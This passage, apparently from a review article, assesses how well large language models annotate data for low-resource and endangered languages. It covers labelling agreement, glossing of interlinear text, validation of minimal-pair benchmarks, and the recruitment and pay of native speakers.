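This has the same flaw as Gilardi and colleagues' comparison for ChatGPT, because it counts a repeated mistake as agreement. Kholodna and colleagues had also set the model's randomness to nearly zero, so its labels had little room to vary between runs.

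The paper's own figures show how misleading a model's agreement with itself can be. Llama 2 70B had a kappa of 0.88 with itself in Bambara, but only 18% of its labels matched the human ones. At least half of the words in each test sentence weren't part of a name or date, so a program that marked nothing would have done far better. Bad formatting explains some of this, because a reply that skipped a word counted as entirely wrong in the accuracy score and was left out of kappa. However, at most 17 of the 50 sentences had this problem.

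### Several models and a human check

In *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR*, Hasan, Rain and colleagues (2026) describe a more cautious design, which they used to label 6,908 Bangla passages about literature and culture. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Llama 3.3 label each passage separately. The method gives less weight to labels that don't fit the passage's meaning, then takes the majority label, and people check the results. The team keeps the passages on which the models disagreed, because disagreement may mean that the text is ambiguous.

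This is sensible, but it is impossible to know how well it worked because the paper doesn't report how often the models agreed, how many labels people checked or how many of those were wrong. It reports only that the human check confirmed that the models can agree on a wrong label. The missing figures matter more in Bangla than they would in English because the three models probably learned much of their Bangla from the same web pages, so they are likely to share mistakes.

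The same team also tested whether they could manage with fewer speakers by translating a labelled dataset into other languages. They conclude that translation often loses the implied meaning that the labels depend on. This is plausible, but they relied on automatic similarity scores. One of these, which counts shared words, was near zero for almost every translation into Chinese, probably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Having a few speakers read a hundred translated passages would have provided better evidence.

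### Speakers correcting labels made in English

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to false statements, reports how well speakers and a model agreed. Annotators marked phrases in the chatbots' replies as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Doing this consistently took a lot of practice. To avoid training every speaker from scratch, the researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate the replies into English, and an experienced annotator labelled the translations. Two native speakers of each language then corrected the labels while reading the original text.

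The speakers corrected 200 lines in each language. The researchers also had Gemini label the original replies. These are the kappas:

| Language | Between the two speakers | Between Gemini and the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The Yoruba speakers agreed with each other the most and with Gemini the least. Anchoring probably explains part of their high agreement, since both started from the same set of labels, while the English annotators worked independently. The speakers didn't see Gemini's labels, so its lower score in Yoruba is more likely to reflect a real weakness. It was weakest at recognising confirmation, with a kappa of 0.53.

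The speakers also caught problems that an English-speaking team would have missed. Both German speakers rejected labels that treated some adjectives, such as *bildhafte* ("vivid"), as praise. Hindi speakers noticed that the test statements, which the publisher said came from professional translators, read like old machine translations and were sometimes ungrammatical. In a blind comparison of three versions of 50 items, they preferred a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro most often and the supposedly professional one least often. Having a model produce three translations and a speaker choose the best is a good division of labour because both tasks are quick.

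Knowledge of the language can also improve the prompt. When the researchers kept the instructions in English but gave the example phrases in Yoruba, Gemini's agreement with one speaker rose from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68, and its agreement with the other rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

### Glossing endangered languages

Some annotation requires a linguist as well as a speaker. To document an endangered language, linguists record people talking, write down what they say and add the meaning and grammar of each word underneath, followed by a translation. They use the result, called interlinear glossed text, to write grammars and teaching materials. Here is a simplified example from Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, meaning "she poked her tongue out":

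| Tsez | mahor | mec | boxik'no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | outside | tongue | push out (past, unwitnessed) |

Fully glossing a text takes about an hour of expert work per minute of recording, according to *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (Shimoji, 2026). When a language has only a few elderly speakers, this work leaves less time to check the analysis with them.

In *Prompt and circumstance*, Elsner and Liu (2025) had GPT-4o suggest three glosses for each word. The prompt contained the sentence, its translation, a few earlier sentences with the same word or a similar one, and the glosses that linguists had most often given the word. The translation helps with words that have several meanings. For example, *mec* can mean "language" or "tongue", and in one sentence a simple lookup program chose "language" while GPT-4o chose "tongue".

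The table shows the share of words with the right gloss in five of the seven languages they tested. The specialised model is a small network that won a glossing competition in 2023.

| Language | Lookup | GPT-4o, first suggestion | GPT-4o, best of three | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsez | 69% | 75% | 84% | 81% |
| Lezgi | 26% | 76% | 83% | 79% |
| Uspanteko | 69% | 65% | 76% | 73% |
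| Arapaho | 72% | 66% | 71% | 79% |
| Gitksan | 20% | 26% | 28% | 21% |

GPT-4o's first suggestion was no better than the specialised model's in most languages, and in two it was worse than simple lookup. GPT-4o is useful because it gives a linguist three options, which in Tsez would reduce the share of words to gloss by hand from 25% to 16%. However, the test used a program instead of a linguist to pick the suggestion closest to the known answer. A linguist would sometimes pick the wrong one and would need time to read all three. The suggestions also helped least in Gitksan, the language most in need of them because it had only 31 glossed sentences to learn from.

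Unlike the specialised network, a large language model can also follow written advice. Many Tsez verbs use the same form for a past-tense main verb ("got up") and a subordinate verb ("having got up"), and GPT-4o often confused the two. Elsner and Liu had it compare pairs of examples and write its own rules for telling the two uses apart. With the rules in the prompt, errors involving the subordinate form fell from 391 to 346, though overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. One of the rules was false, and a linguist who knows Tsez could have replaced it with a better one.

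### What to check first

Shimoji trained small networks on 47 minutes of glossed recordings of Irabu, a language of southern Japan, instead of using a large language model. The networks divide words into meaningful parts, assign each part a grammatical class, such as noun or case particle, and then gloss it. On new text, 63.6% of words needed no correction.

The experiment also shows that linguists help most by supplying the correct classes. With the correct classes from Shimoji, the networks got 93.7% of the grammatical glosses right, compared with 89.3% without classes. Almost all of this gain disappeared when the networks predicted the classes themselves, because a wrong class was worse than none. Where the predicted class was wrong, the networks got only 22% of glosses right, compared with 49% without any class.

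A linguist should therefore correct the classes first, which is fairly quick because there are only 32, and then have the program redo the glosses. This leaves about 40% fewer gloss errors to correct than if the networks had no classes. With correct classes, the networks also learned as much from 23 minutes of recordings as from 47 minutes without classes.

*GlossAssist* (Shandilya, Buchholz and Palmer, 2026) presents a tool that learns from each decision a linguist makes. It suggests glosses from a list of known word parts, and the linguist accepts, rejects or edits them. The tool adds accepted glosses to the list, so its suggestions should improve as the work goes on. It can't gloss a word part that isn't on the list, so the linguist has to do more of the early work by hand.

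If the linguist accepts an error, it can also join the list and come back as a suggestion. Shandilya and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept suggestions too readily in long sessions, and they plan to display the model's confidence. Shimoji warns that without an audit, a model's errors could be "ratified into the record". Later readers would probably notice such errors in a widely spoken language, but there may be nobody who can if the last fluent speakers have died.

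### Whether suggestions save time

None of these three studies measured how much time suggestions save, but Shimoji's figures give a rough upper limit. If the hour of work per recorded minute were spread evenly over the words, and the 63.6% that need no correction took no time, the work would take 22 minutes. The real saving must be smaller, because a linguist still has to read the correct words and spends part of the hour on transcription and translation. GlossAssist records the time of every decision, so it could be used to measure the saving, but Shandilya and colleagues have only announced user studies so far.

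The evidence from linguists who have tried glossing models is discouraging. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which linguists used an earlier model on three languages. For two of the languages, they agreed that correcting the model's glosses would be harder than starting from scratch. This is their opinion rather than a measurement of the time taken, but it is still a reason for people not to use the tool.

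Ginn and colleagues have since built a better model, which makes about 7 errors per 100 glosses in Tsez but 60 in Gitksan. They suggest showing its glosses only where they are likely to be good enough. They test this using perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a sample of glossed text. Perplexity tracked the error rate closely across the languages they evaluated (r² = 0.95), but measuring it still requires a small sample that a linguist has glossed.

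### When models replace speakers as checkers

Speakers also check tests of how well models know a language. One common type uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar or usage, only one of which should be acceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Such tests now exist for more than a hundred languages. One collection covers 101 of them, but no human checked its pairs.

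Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models could do the checking. In one experiment, three models chose the better sentence in each of 348 English pairs, and about 20 people had judged each pair. The models agreed with the majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But in 19 pairs, most people hadn't supported the intended answer. The models found only 9% to 20% of these, while a single person found 47%, though these shares are rough because there were so few such pairs. The models agreed with people so often mainly because they nearly always accepted the intended answer, which was usually right.

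Asking a model to rate each sentence separately catches more bad pairs, but also rejects many good ones. This is how Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers:

| | Gemini rejects the pair | Gemini keeps the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Most speakers support the intended answer | 341 | 1,240 |
| Most speakers don't | 85 | 27 |

A team that deleted every pair Gemini rejected would lose a fifth of the good pairs and keep a quarter of the bad ones. The lost pairs are also unusually hard for other models. In one of them, 11 of the 12 speakers preferred a sentence with the word *copinages* to one with the English loan *plugs*. Six of the seven model-based checking methods rejected this pair, and eight of the ten models tested got it wrong.

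Across the English and French tests, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini rejected than on those it kept. Deleting every pair Gemini rejected raised their scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. The models' ranking barely changed, but all their scores were too high. A repeat in Dutch showed the same pattern, with a smaller rise of 1.6 points. Pairs that a single person rejects are also harder for models than the rest, so part of the effect comes from general difficulty. For English and French, though, the effect was larger when a model did the rejecting.

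Tang and Qu did not test any low-resource languages. Models are weaker in these languages, so the distortion could well be worse. They advise sending the rejected pairs to people instead of deleting them. In Quebec French, people would then check 426 pairs instead of 1,693. This would miss the 27 bad pairs that Gemini kept, so speakers should also check a random sample of the kept pairs.

### Finding and paying speakers

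The ten annotators for *Pushback in a Haystack* were co-authors or people the researchers knew. For a separate experiment with 300 people, the team used the crowdwork platform Prolific, but only in English, German and Chinese. To keep out bots, they asked the Chinese speakers to write out a line of a Tang dynasty poem by hand. Recruiting through friends makes it easier to confirm that someone speaks Yoruba, but it produces a small group with similar backgrounds. Such a group is more of a problem for deciding what counts as hate speech than for marking grammar.

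These studies contain little information about what speakers earn. Kholodna and colleagues based their cost estimate on a price per 200 sentences, which comes to $233.50 per person for all the Bambara training sentences. This figure doesn't show whether the hourly wage was fair, because a careful annotator may take much longer than a careless one.

Their results do suggest a way to pay annotators more. If labels for a well-chosen fifth of the sentences train an equally good classifier, a team could spend the same $700 on that fifth and pay five times as much per sentence. Some of the increase would only make up for extra effort, because sentences that are hard for a classifier probably take people longer too.

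### Who controls the data

Sending a recording's text to a commercial model gives an outside company access to any family stories or conversations in it that the speakers agreed to share with one linguist. Elsner and Liu used texts that were already public. They write that a real fieldwork project would have to consult the community first, and that the concerns would be much more serious with a model that a company controls. They also want researchers to make sure nobody publishes a model's glosses as if a person had written them.

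Small networks like Shimoji's avoid part of this problem, because a linguist can train and run them without sending the text to a company. But they can't follow written advice, as GPT-4o did for Tsez. An open language model could in principle follow such advice while running on the team's own computer, but Elsner and Liu chose GPT-4o because earlier studies had found open models poor at linguistic tasks. Open models have improved since that choice in 2025, so a team should test a current one before it sends a community's recordings to a company.
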